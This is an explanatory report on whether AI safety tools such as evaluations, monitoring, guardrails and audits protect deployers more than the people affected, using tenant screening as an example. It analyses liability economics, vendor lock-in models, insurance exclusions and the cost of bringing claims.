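# Why AI safety tooling serves deployers more than affected people, and whether that can change

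## AI safety tools, the firms that buy them and the people affected

Employers, landlords, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to sort applications, review claims and answer questions from the public. Organisations that use AI systems on or with other people are called deployers. The systems make mistakes, some of them unlawful, and a market has grown for products that test and monitor the systems and block their worst outputs. "Safety" in this market means protection from everyday harms such as a wrongful rejection or dangerous advice. The customer is normally the deployer or the AI vendor that supplied the system, and seldom a job applicant or benefit claimant.

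Critics conclude that AI safety tools protect the organisations that buy them, mostly from lawsuits and embarrassment, and do much less for the people affected by the AI. Whether the critics are right depends on what the tools check and who controls them.

### Four tools in one letting office

Suppose an American landlord with two thousand apartments buys a chatbot and a screening model from an AI vendor. The chatbot answers questions on the listings page about rent, pets and viewings, and the model scores every application. Both are ordinary products. According to *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, screening tools gather an applicant's credit, criminal, employment, income and eviction records into a report for the owner. Some also use machine learning to predict how reliable a renter the applicant will be, and give the owner a score or a recommendation.

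**Evaluation** means testing an AI system's behaviour against chosen criteria, usually before use. The vendor might run the screening model over old applications and check whether the people with high scores paid their rent. That test can find tenants who scored well and then defaulted, but it misses applicants who scored badly and would have paid, because they never got a lease and so have no payment record. Someone would have to request a different evaluation to look for such errors, such as one that compares the scores of applicants who have similar rent histories but different sources of income.

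**Monitoring** means recording and checking a system's behaviour while it is in use. Here it gives the landlord a dashboard showing the number of chats, the response times and the share of applicants who fall below the cut-off score. The software would flag a sudden jump in rejections if somebody had set it to do so.

A **guardrail** is software that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks or changes some of them. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao describes one sold by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. It sits between the chatbot and the language model that writes the answers. When someone types a message, the software first passes the text to Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to recognise hazardous content such as violence or sexual material. Cloudflare's customer chooses whether to check messages, replies or both,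 which hazard categories to use, and whether to ignore, flag or block a match. The customer also gets the logs. In making the case to buyers, Liao mentions user safety, brand reputation and two EU laws.

Suppose a landlord's chatbot politely tells someone that the building does not take housing vouchers, the public subsidy that pays part of a poorer tenant's rent. Many US states and cities forbid landlords from refusing vouchers, but a filter for violent or obscene text would very probably let the sentence through. A different kind of filter could catch it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, describes guardrail models that apply a company's written policy to new text, so the landlord would only need to add a line about vouchers. The uses Nolan mentions are instead keeping a customer-service chatbot from being rude or from revealing the company's internal refund rules.

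In an **audit**, someone outside the team that built an AI system assesses it against a standard. The landlord or the vendor might hire a firm to check whether the screening model complies with fair-housing law. The firm gives its report to the client, who usually decides whether anyone else can read it.

In the letting office, control over the tools would typically look like this:

| Tool | Who chooses the test | Who pays | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
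|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The AI vendor, sometimes the landlord | The AI vendor, which passes the cost on | The AI vendor; the landlord may get a summary | The AI vendor can change the model; the landlord can refuse to buy it |
| Monitoring | The landlord, from the tool seller's options | The landlord | The landlord's staff | The landlord |
| Guardrail | The landlord, by picking categories or writing a policy | The landlord | The landlord, in the logs; the person chatting sees an error message | The landlord |
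| Audit | Whoever commissions it | The same party | The client, and others if the client or the law allows | The landlord or the AI vendor |

Applicants appear once in the table, as readers of an error message. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports a similar gap across the field, where the communities most affected by AI harms have too few ways to take part in safety work. This was a finding of more than forty-five researchers, engineers and policy specialists who met in San Francisco in November 2024.

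Nothing in the technology requires this arrangement. In 2024, the tenant-screening company SafeRent settled a lawsuit brought by rejected applicants. The settlement requires a third party accepted by the plaintiffs to validate any new screening score before SafeRent uses it (Fortune, 2024). This gives people affected by the score, in this one case, a say in who checks it.

### Users and people who never touch the system

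The letting office involves four groups, and people tend to blur two of them, users and affected people, by calling both "users". The landlord is the deployer and the software company is the AI vendor. The chatbot's users are the people who type questions into it, while the screening model's users are the landlord's staff, who read the scores. An affected person is anyone whose life an AI system's output changes, whether or not they used or chose the system. Someone who asks the chatbot about vouchers is both a user and an affected person. A rejected applicant may never have used the chatbot, and knows the screening model only through a rejection email.

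An AI safety tool can serve its users well and do nothing for the person affected. If a rental applicant's screening report contains a stranger's eviction, the guardrail can keep the chatbot courteous, the monitoring can show normal traffic, and the staff can get their score on time, but the applicant still loses the apartment. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, of which about 17,200 concerned inaccurate information. These figures don't give an error rate, because complaints are not a sample of all screenings. Advocacy groups also told GAO that an algorithm may produce a recommendation without disclosing which data it used or how it weighted them. In that case, neither the property owner nor the renter can find the mistake.

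One screening company in the same market told GAO that it also lets renters review their background information before they apply and send the owner comments on it.

Outsiders can check chatbots more easily than screening scores. Open Communities (2024), a fair-housing nonprofit near Chicago, took up a complaint from Liz Richardson after a property manager's AI leasing agent told her that it would not accept her housing assistance. If a screening score had caused the refusal, she would have had no written statement to report. The nonprofit spent months investigating what the chatbot said about vouchers at more than 100 properties, then sued in September 2023. The defendants included the manager, Harbor Group, and PERQ, which supplied the AI system, according to Evanston Now. In a January 2024 settlement, the defendants agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income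 and accepted two years of monitoring by Open Communities. The financial terms are confidential. The problem came to light because a user complained and a nonprofit had the staff to investigate.

### Four questions that evidence can answer

"The tools serve deployers" is too loose to test as it stands. It breaks down into four questions:

1. **Who pays?** The buyer picks the product and usually the settings. Payment alone proves little, since landlords also pay for smoke alarms.
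2. **Which harms does the tool measure?** A filter for obscenity and a test for wrongful rejections are both "safety" products, and only the second concerns the rejected applicant.
3. **Who receives the findings?** A dashboard that only the landlord can open tells an applicant nothing.
4. **What can an affected person do with them?** Suppose an audit finds that the model scores voucher holders too low. To benefit, a rejected applicant has to learn of the finding, connect it to a particular rejection, and have some way to get the decision reversed or win compensation.

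The strongest counterargument is that a safety tool can protect people even if its buyer has other motives. Landlords install smoke alarms partly because of inspectors and insurers, but the alarms still wake tenants. If harm leads to lawsuits, a firm that wants to avoid them has a reason to prevent the harm. The law firm Spencer Fane warns landlords that anyone can test a leasing chatbot remotely and anonymously, and that each conversation leaves a written record. A landlord that takes the advice, asks its own chatbot about vouchers and corrects the answer helps every later applicant with a voucher. Firms may also want to protect their reputations. François and colleagues write that reputational risk often remains a key reason for firms to adopt safety measures where regulation is unsettled.

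This argument works as long as the cheapest way to reduce the exposure also reduces the harm. The landlord could instead have the chatbot answer every question about vouchers with the office telephone number. A member of staff would then turn voucher holders away by phone, leaving no written record in the logs. Which course is cheaper depends a good deal on what the law makes the landlord pay for and how likely the landlord is to have to pay.

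### The law behind a deployer's exposure, December 2026

**US discrimination law.** The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in renting based on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or family status. It does not forbid discrimination based on voucher use. A voucher holder who relies on the Act therefore often needs to argue disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Open Communities argued that a high share of the voucher holders whom the chatbot turned away were Black. Disparate impact matters for AI systems generally, because intent to discriminate can seldom be proved when a scoring model makes the decision.

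The federal government is now moving away from this theory. In January the federal housing department proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules under the Act and leaving the matter to the courts (HUD, 2026). In August it issued a supplementary notice proposing the same for its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers recipients of federal money (HUD, 2026). Comments closed on October 9, according to *Memo to Members* (NLIHC, 2026), a low-income housing coalition's bulletin. No final rule appears to have followed by early December.

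The practical effect is limited. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and HUD cannot repeal that ruling. Under Title VI, private plaintiffs have been unable to bring such claims since 2001, so that change would end only the department's own enforcement. States can also act. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, fourteen attorneys general said on September 17 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (NFHA, 2026).

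In the meantime, deployers lose guidance. In April 2024 HUD published advice on tenant screening that covered AI. In February 2025 GAO noticed that the advice was no longer on HUD's website and received two explanations. One was that HUD was reviewing the advice for consistency with an executive order. The other was that HUD was only updating the site and the advice still applied.

AI vendors face legal risk too. SafeRent scored rental applicants and left the decision to landlords, but a judge refused to dismiss claims that its algorithm still played a role in access to housing, Fortune reported.

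The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires screening companies to follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. A landlord who rejects someone because of a report must tell them so. The Act addresses errors such as a stranger's eviction appearing on an applicant's report, but it does much less about a model that weighs accurate records unfairly. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue unfair or deceptive practices.

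All these laws need enforcement. Private nonprofits process most US housing discrimination complaints, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). They and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. NFHA, whose members depend partly on federal grants, says attempts to cut that funding forced most of the groups to reduce services. It warns against taking the drop in complaints as a sign of less discrimination.

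US product liability is mostly state law and mostly concerns bodily injury and property damage. It may therefore help the family of a chatbot user who was physically harmed, but it offers little to someone who lost an apartment because of an AI system. Courts are also still working out when software counts as a product.

**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and record-keeping on "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The list does not name private letting, though a tenant score that assesses creditworthiness may fall under the credit entry.

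The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. As under the original 1985 directive, claimants do not have to prove fault. The revision adds a power for courts to order companies to disclose evidence. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. Under its preamble, discrimination or purely financial loss alone is not grounds for a claim.

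A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped with some claims outside product law. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected tenant in Europe who suspects the score was biased must rely mainly on national discrimination and data protection law, and has to find evidence without the directive's disclosure rules.

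## How liability shapes which tools a deployer buys

A landlord can lower the risk of a lawsuit over vouchers by correcting the chatbot or by having it refer voucher questions to a phone line. Economists worked out decades before chatbots when a firm will pay to prevent harm and when it will do better by avoiding liability for it.

### A firm that pays for all the harm it causes

The economic theory of liability treats safety as something a firm buys until more of it isn't worth the money. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident costs its victim 100. With no care, the chance of an accident is 15%. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, and high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%.

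| Care | Cost of care | Average harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Economists call moderate care efficient here because it gives the lowest total of care costs and harm. Moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2 of harm. Some people are still hurt when care is efficient. Shavell mostly sets aside fairness and who bears the losses, partly because taxes and benefits can redistribute income. Anyone who thinks a wrongly rejected applicant deserves redress whatever it costs will want more care than is efficient.

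If victims cannot claim compensation, the firm bears only the cost of care, so it takes none. Under strict liability, it has to pay for all the harm it causes. Its total costs are then 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so it chooses moderate care without anyone telling it which precautions to take.

Most accident law instead uses negligence, under which a firm pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. If the court sets the standard correctly, firms again take moderate care. But a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do the risky thing less often. In Shavell's illustration, people leash their dogs properly but walk them too much. An employer might likewise test its screening model to the expected standard and then run it on every vacancy, including those where a manager could have read all twenty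 applications.

### Four ways to avoid paying

The good result depends on the firm paying whenever it causes harm. The firm cares about its expected liability, which is the loss multiplied by the chance of having to pay for it. A 10% chance of paying $100,000 is an expected liability of $10,000.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the problem in one line of algebra. A firm spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of causing harm h. Society wants the firm to minimise

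x + p(x) × h

but the firm minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that someone sues after being harmed, and y is everything the firm owns. If q is below 1, or the harm is larger than the firm's assets, the firm takes too little care.

Three of the escape routes work through q. The harm may go unnoticed, as when a rental applicant gets a standard rejection email and never learns that the score relied on a stranger's eviction. Or the applicant may suspect the score but be unable to prove that it caused the rejection. Shavell's examples are health and environmental damage, which can be hard to trace to a source.

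The harm may also be too small to sue over. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) imagines a precaution that would certainly prevent a harm and costs one hundredth as much as the harm. If the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, nobody sues and the firm skips the precaution. A thousand applicants who each lose a $50 application fee to a faulty score are in roughly this position, unless they can sue as a group.

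Finally, a deployer can avoid some liability by having too little money to pay. A start-up with $1 million in assets that causes $5 million of harm can lose at most $1 million, so it treats the harm as a fifth of its true size.

One remedy is to multiply the damages. If only one victim in ten gets paid, a court could award each successful claimant ten times the loss, and the firm would again face the full cost of the harm. This doesn't work if the firm cannot pay the damages.

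Regulation is the other obvious remedy, because a rule can bind a firm before anyone is hurt. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares regulation with liability on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Regulators usually know less than the firm does, and in the 1983 model they can only set one standard for all firms, which is too strict for low-risk firms and too lax for high-risk ones. Using both systems is generally best, but if lawsuits are rare enough or firms' assets small enough, liability adds nothing to what regulation achieves alone.

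### Tool A and Tool B

The firm in Shavell's model can buy only care, but a deployer can also buy protection from claims. A hypothetical example shows how much difference this option makes.

Suppose a screening system causes $5 million of harm a year to the people it rejects, and 2% of that harm turns into paid claims. The deployer's expected liability is $100,000. A thorough evaluation that finds and corrects wrongful rejections would cost $100,000 and halve the harm. The deployer doesn't buy it because it would save only $50,000 in claims, even though it would prevent $2.5 million of harm.

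Tool B costs $60,000 and leaves the harm unchanged. It produces a file of policies, test certificates and sign-offs that makes the deployer look careful in court, which cuts successful claims by 80%. The deployer buys it because it saves $80,000 in claims, for a net gain of $20,000. For society, the $60,000 only shifts $80,000 of losses from the deployer back to the people it rejected.

If half of the harm leads to paid claims, expected liability rises to $2.5 million. Tool A then saves the deployer $1.25 million, which makes it clearly worth buying. Tool B saves $2 million, so the deployer wants it too. The table shows the deployer's total yearly cost for tools and claims, including a middle case in which 10% of the harm leads to paid claims.

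| The deployer buys | Bill if 2% of harm is paid for | Bill if 10% is paid for | Bill if 50% is paid for | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $5 million |
| Tool A | $150,000 | $350,000 | $1,350,000 | $2.5 million |
| Tool B | $80,000 | $160,000 | $560,000 | $5 million |
| Both | $170,000 | $210,000 | $410,000 | $2.5 million |

The 10% column is troubling because Tool B keeps the deployer from buying Tool A. If Tool B did not exist, the deployer would buy Tool A once more than 4% of the harm led to paid claims. With Tool B on the market, that threshold rises to 20%, because a deployer that already has Tool B has few claims left for Tool A to prevent. Between 4% and 20%, the deployer therefore buys protection from claims instead of a tool that prevents harm.

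Multiplying damages does not remove the deployer's reason to buy Tool B either. At the 2% claim rate, awarding fifty times the loss would raise expected liability to the full $5 million. The deployer would then buy Tool A, but it would also have a stronger reason to buy Tool B.

Courts could make Tool B worthless by disregarding paperwork that did not reduce harm. The deployer would then buy only Tool A in both the 10% and the 50% case. This is hard because courts cannot observe care directly. In Shavell's account, firms may take too much care, as a margin of safety, when courts sometimes misjudge it. A firm that knows which kinds of care a judge can see would presumably spend the extra money on those.

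Legal scholars still disagree about what should count as care in an AI case. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care, and they apply the idea to housing discrimination and biased hiring. They expect both sides in a lawsuit to use it, since a claimant could point to a missing safeguard and a deployer could point to one that was in place. The proposal rewards the use of Tool A if courts ask whether the safeguard prevented wrongful rejections, but Tool B is enough if they ask only whether the safeguard existed.

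Real products are seldom as distinct as these two. The same log that helps a landlord defend against a lawsuit may help a tenant win one, and documenting a system can reveal an error that somebody then corrects. The example also takes the claim rate as given. Most people harmed by an AI system never bring a claim, for reasons the next section explains.

### When the vendor controls the evidence

A deployer often cannot see how the system it has bought works. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this problem with two players, an AI vendor and a deployer. The regulator appears only as fixed penalties and audit powers.

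The vendor moves first, choosing how auditable the system is, meaning how far others can inspect it, and how much mitigation to do, meaning work that lowers the chance of harm. The deployer sees both choices and adopts the system only if its auditability meets the minimum set by a procurement rule or certificate. After adopting, the deployer chooses how much to monitor. Harm then either happens or doesn't, and the regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is usable evidence.

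The vendor's payoff is

income from the sale − cost of auditability − cost of mitigation − penalty × chance of harm × (chance of evidence + Δ)

where Δ is the extra exposure that comes from independent audits. More auditability and more monitoring both raise the chance of evidence. The deployer's payoff is

value of the system − cost of integration − cost of monitoring − exposure × chance of harm × (1 − recourse × chance of evidence)

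"Exposure" is how much of the harm the deployer bears. "Recourse" is the share of that loss the deployer can recover from the vendor if it has evidence. The model divides recourse by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost, the cost of changing vendors after the deployer has built its work around one. It does this because a customer who cannot leave has little bargaining power in a dispute.

**The deployer's choice.** The deployer monitors until the last bit of monitoring costs as much as it brings in. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, most of the quantities equal 1, the auditability floor is 0.2, and the chance of harm starts at 0.6 before any mitigation. Monitoring, m, then satisfies

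m = (0.6 − mitigation) × exp(−0.2 − m) ÷ (1 + s)

The deployer weighs the cost of a little more monitoring against the extra money that monitoring helps it recover. A higher switching cost reduces that extra money, so the deployer monitors less, because it has little use for evidence it cannot act on.

**The vendor's choice.** The vendor sets auditability at the floor and goes no higher. Once it has made the sale, more openness costs money and creates evidence against it. It chooses mitigation by the formula

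mitigation = (penalty ÷ cost of mitigation) × (H + Δ)

where, with the example's numbers, H = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) ÷ (1 + m). H is the chance of evidence plus a small bonus. The bonus is there because a safer system gives the deployer less reason to monitor, and the vendor benefits from that too. If the deployer doesn't monitor at all, H is only 0.18, which is the chance of evidence that comes from meeting the floor.

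Burnat and Davidson compare the result with the level of mitigation that would be best for society. In their example that level is 0.6, which is enough to remove the harm entirely. They call it proxy compliance when the vendor meets the visible requirement but mitigates below that level.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit exposure (Δ) | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
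| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

When switching vendors is difficult, the deployer barely monitors and the vendor removes just over a third of the harm. Making switching easier cuts the remaining harm by about 27%. Adding independent audits eliminates the rest, and the deployer stops monitoring because no harm remains to be found.

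The third row makes easier switching look more useful than it is. Burnat and Davidson calculate in an appendix that audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough to eliminate harm in this example at any switching cost. The combined reform uses more than twice that amount, so the audits alone would have eliminated the harm.

### Four levers on the vendor

Burnat and Davidson use the model to study four policies.

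**Audit rights** raise Δ directly by letting an outsider test the system without depending on the vendor's permission or the deployer's effort. An auditor who relies on the vendor for access, or who cannot publish bad results, adds little to Δ. The vendor or deployer often pays the auditor too, which a later section examines. Documents a vendor prepares about itself raise auditability rather than Δ, and Burnat and Davidson put much of the EU AI Act's paperwork in this category. The EU AI Office's power to run its own evaluations of general-purpose models is an audit right.

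**Portability** means a deployer can take its data, prompts and settings to another vendor. This lowers the switching cost, which makes a threat to leave believable and monitoring more worthwhile. It helps affected people only if the deployer has reason to care about the harm. The worked example assumes that the deployer's exposure is 1. If exposure is instead 0.02, a value suggested by the 2% claim rate above, easier switching lowers expected harm only from about 0.418 to 0.413 in the same equations. A landlord who rarely pays for wrongful rejections gains little from being able to change screening companies over them.

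Incident reporting gives the regulator evidence of harm through a channel the vendor does not control. Its effect depends on the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form, multiplied by the penalty that follows. A legal duty to report adds little if companies define incidents narrowly or nobody reads the reports.

Under **outcome-linked liability**, the vendor pays because harm occurred, whether or not its own records show why. This is closest to Shavell's strict liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is only partly outcome-linked, because claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, and it doesn't cover most rejected applicants.

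Burnat and Davidson call audit rights the strongest single lever, but their algebra does not really support ranking them above incident reporting and outcome-linked liability. The mitigation formula adds the exposure from each of these policies, so equal amounts of exposure have the same effect. One policy could still be much stronger in practice if it created much more exposure, but the model takes those amounts as given.

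The numbers are also illustrative. The model was not fitted to data, so a harm of 0.37 does not describe any real product. It covers one vendor at one moment, with no competitors and no reputation to lose. Burnat and Davidson suggest testing the model where purchasing rules changed at different times in comparable sectors, or where deployers switched vendors. If they are right, deployers that are more locked in should have similar paperwork to those that are less locked in, but worse outcomes.

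A more basic limit is that affected people are not players in the model. They suffer the harm, but they cannot complain, sue or take their business elsewhere. Anything they might do is reflected only in fixed values for the deployer's exposure, incident reporting and outcome-linked liability. The model also assumes that evidence always helps the deployer by letting it recover money from the vendor. A real employer that monitors its hiring system may find proof of its own discrimination, which a rejected applicant's lawyer could later demand, so some deployers will prefer not to monitor.

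### Reputation and contracts

If people avoid products that hurt them, a firm has a reason to be careful even where nobody can sue. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that liability to customers is often not worth having, because sales fall when consumers think a product is dangerous and many products have to meet safety regulations anyway. They report that empirical studies of several widely sold products found no measurable gain in safety from product liability. For every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides together also spend more than a dollar on average in legal costs.

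This argument fits some AI products well. A widely used chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice will get bad press, and its users can switch to a competitor. In the invented example, Tool A would break even at the 2% claim rate if the harm also cost the deployer $100,000 a year in lost business.

But Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for strangers, people a firm harms who are not its customers. Their examples are fishermen hurt by an oil spill and homeowners near a chemical plant that explodes. These victims cannot punish the firm by buying less, so the case for liability is stronger. Rejected applicants are in much the same position toward the company that sells the screening model. The landlord is the customer, and may be content with a model that rejects too many people as long as the apartments fill. Applicants can avoid a landlord with a bad reputation only if they learn about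 the problem and have somewhere else to live.

Products with few buyers get less attention from consumers and regulators, and Polinsky and Shavell think liability is more likely to be worthwhile for these products. A specialised scoring model sold to a few hundred property managers is a better example than a famous chatbot.

Contracts can shift losses between firms. A landlord might require the screening company to pay any claims caused by its scores, which would give the company a reason to improve them. But a contract can shift only what the landlord would have paid. If the landlord expects to pay $100,000 on $5 million of harm, a contract can move that $100,000 to the screening company, but the applicants still bear the other $4.9 million.

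### When more liability makes things worse

A deployer facing higher liability can also stop using the AI system on the people who might sue, an option neither tool covers. This matters most where the system benefits those people.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies the problem in medicine. A 2024 US federal rule forbids healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through clinical algorithms. The duty falls on the provider, even if the company that built the algorithm made it less accurate for some patients. In the paper's model, the company first chooses how accurate its AI will be for two groups of patients, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A physician then decides case by case whether to consult the AI. The physician bears a liability cost for following a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient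 if the AI is less accurate for that group.

The physician consults the AI only when unsure which of two treatments is right. Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 to the patient, the AI is correct 80% of the time, and consulting it has a net cost of 0.1. Under Luan and colleagues' formula, a physician who faces no liability consults the AI whenever the first treatment seems between 30% and 70% likely to be right. If there is also a liability cost, which the physician weighs at 0.5, the range for disadvantaged patients shrinks to between 40% and 60%. For advantaged patients, the range would stay at 30% to 70% with a tool of the same accuracy. The rule was meant to protect disadvantaged patients, but they get less help from a tool that would on average have improved their treatment.

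That calculation holds the AI's accuracy fixed, but the company can change it. As liability rises further, the company loses business from physicians who avoid the tool, so it spends more on accuracy for disadvantaged patients. Past a certain point, it switches to a design equally accurate for everyone, which in the model removes the liability. AI use for disadvantaged patients therefore falls and then recovers. This is an argument against moderate liability at least as much as against high liability.

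In the model, requiring equal accuracy by law does not always help disadvantaged patients. The company may comply by making the AI much worse for advantaged patients and only slightly better for disadvantaged ones. If insurers also pay physicians for each use, physicians may consult the AI too often, and both groups can end up worse off. If using the AI instead loses physicians money or hurts their reputation, Luan and colleagues find that the mandate helps disadvantaged patients and harms only the advantaged group.

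Some of this comes from simplifications. Under the real rule, unequal accuracy is not automatically unlawful, and equal accuracy is not a guaranteed defence. Luan and colleagues also leave out malpractice claims and measure patients' welfare without counting any compensation patients receive. They say they are not arguing against regulating unequal algorithms. The rule was still in force in October 2026, but enforcement may be moving toward the low end of their scale because federal agencies are under an executive order to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

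The model applies poorly to tenant screening. A patient usually benefits when a physician consults an accurate AI, but an applicant with a housing voucher may be better off if the landlord worries about the score and has a person read the file, provided that person is fairer than the score.

### Insurance as a source of demand

Insurers could become important customers for safety tools, or could require their policyholders to buy them, because an insurer that has to pay a deployer's claims wants to know how careful the deployer is.

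The effect of insurance depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's analysis, if the insurer observes care perfectly and charges a fair price for the remaining risk, a firm that takes more care pays a lower premium. Under strict liability, the firm then chooses the efficient level of care even though it is fully insured. If the insurer cannot observe care, full insurance would leave the firm little reason to be careful. Insurers then typically cover only part of the loss, and the firm takes less care than it should. Evaluations and monitoring logs could help show insurers how much care a deployer takes, which gives insurers a reason to demand them.

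However, insurers pay for claims, and most harm never becomes a claim. In the invented example at 2%, the fair premium is $100,000. Tool A would justify a discount of $50,000 and Tool B a discount of $80,000, so even an insurer that understood the numbers perfectly would prefer Tool B.

For now, many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risk. In July, Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers as preparing to exclude it. Many of these exclusions use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a company that drafts policy forms for American insurers. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in August, with no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. By September, the ISO exclusion was on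 thousands of general liability policies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. That is still a small number in a country with millions of businesses.

Most insurance policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputes over several kinds of cover, and that the market has no clear standard yet. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions too, and names screening job applicants as one of the everyday uses of AI.

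The general liability exclusions may matter less for rejected applicants than for chatbot users. General liability insurance mainly covers harms such as injury and property damage, while employers usually insure against discrimination claims separately. A model that only produces a score also may not count as generative AI.

An exclusion can push demand for tools in opposite directions. If a large employer's insurer used to charge the same premium however carefully the employer used AI, an AI exclusion gives the employer a new reason to reduce claims, through Tool A or Tool B, because it now pays them itself. The employer may also pay for evidence that would persuade an insurer to cover it again. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give insurers the evidence to price AI risk, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster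 than they are adding coverage for it. Kenneally has a product to sell, but her business shows that tool sellers see insurers as a market.

For a small deployer with few assets, an insurance exclusion can instead weaken the incentive to prevent harm. An insurer would have paid successful claimants and might have required some testing. Without insurance, claimants can collect only what the company owns, so once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, it gains little from preventing a larger one.

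For insurers that do offer cover, the cheapest way to compare companies seeking it is a recognised AI standard. Which tools sell then depends on what the standard measures. ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (a different ISO), sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as policies, risk assessments and assigned responsibilities. A company can meet it without showing how many qualified applicants its model rejects. Premium discounts for this kind of certificate would mostly increase demand for software that documents processes. Discounts for a low, independently measured rate of wrongful rejections would increase demand for Tool A, but insurers have a commercial reason to offer them only if wrongful rejections lead to claims.

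## Why people harmed by AI rarely bring claims, and whether help changes that

In the Tool A example, the deployer had little reason to prevent wrongful rejections because only 2% of the harm turned into paid claims. The 2% figure was invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real share for AI systems. Most reasons to expect a low share predate AI. For example, tenants, borrowers and patients with small losses have long found that a lawyer costs more than the claim is worth.

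### A $3,000 claim

Suppose a faulty screening score costs a rental applicant $3,000 in motel bills and higher rent before another landlord says yes. The applicant has a 40% chance of winning in court, so the claim is worth $1,200 on average. A lawyer would need 20 hours and charge $300 an hour, for a total of $6,000. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer whoever wins, so the applicant can expect to lose $4,800 by suing. Stronger evidence would not make suing worthwhile, because even a certain win would mean spending $6,000 to recover $3,000. At a 40% chance of success, the applicant's loss would have to reach $15,000 for hiring a lawyer by the hour to break even.

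**A contingency fee** gives the lawyer a share of the winnings and nothing if the case fails. If the share is a third, the applicant now risks no money and can expect $800. The lawyer can expect $400 for 20 hours, or $20 an hour, and turns the case down. The arrangement helps people who have large claims and no savings. But the lawyer breaks even only if the client has lost at least $45,000, three times the threshold for a client who pays by the hour.

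Some laws, including the Fair Housing Act, let a court order a losing defendant to pay the winner's lawyer. The lawyer would then earn the full $6,000 after a win, which averages out to $2,400 if the chance of winning is 40%. Courts could make up the difference by awarding higher fees in risky cases, but the US Supreme Court largely ruled that out for federal laws of this kind in *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992). A lawyer who depends on such fees therefore has to pick cases that are very likely to succeed.

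**A class action** combines many people's claims in one lawsuit. If the same score cost 5,000 applicants $3,000 each, their claims total $15 million and have an expected value of $6 million. Suppose the case takes 5,000 hours of legal work, which costs $1.5 million. Lawyers charging a one-third fee can expect $2 million, so they take the case. Each applicant can again expect $800. Pooling cuts the cost of legal work from $6,000 to $300 per claim and raises the deployer's expected liability from almost nothing to $6 million.

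A court must first agree that the claims have enough in common. Having been scored by the same model helps the applicants, though the landlord can reply that they were rejected for different reasons. Even if the applicants win, some may not be paid. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a Federal Trade Commission study, looked at settlements in which people had to file a form to receive money, and found that 9% did in the median case. Such a settlement can still deter the company if it has to pay the full sum however many people file.

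The lawyers poor tenants are most likely to meet cannot bring class actions. Most federal money for civil legal aid in the US goes through the Legal Services Corporation, whose rules prohibit these suits, according to its report *The Justice Gap* (2022).

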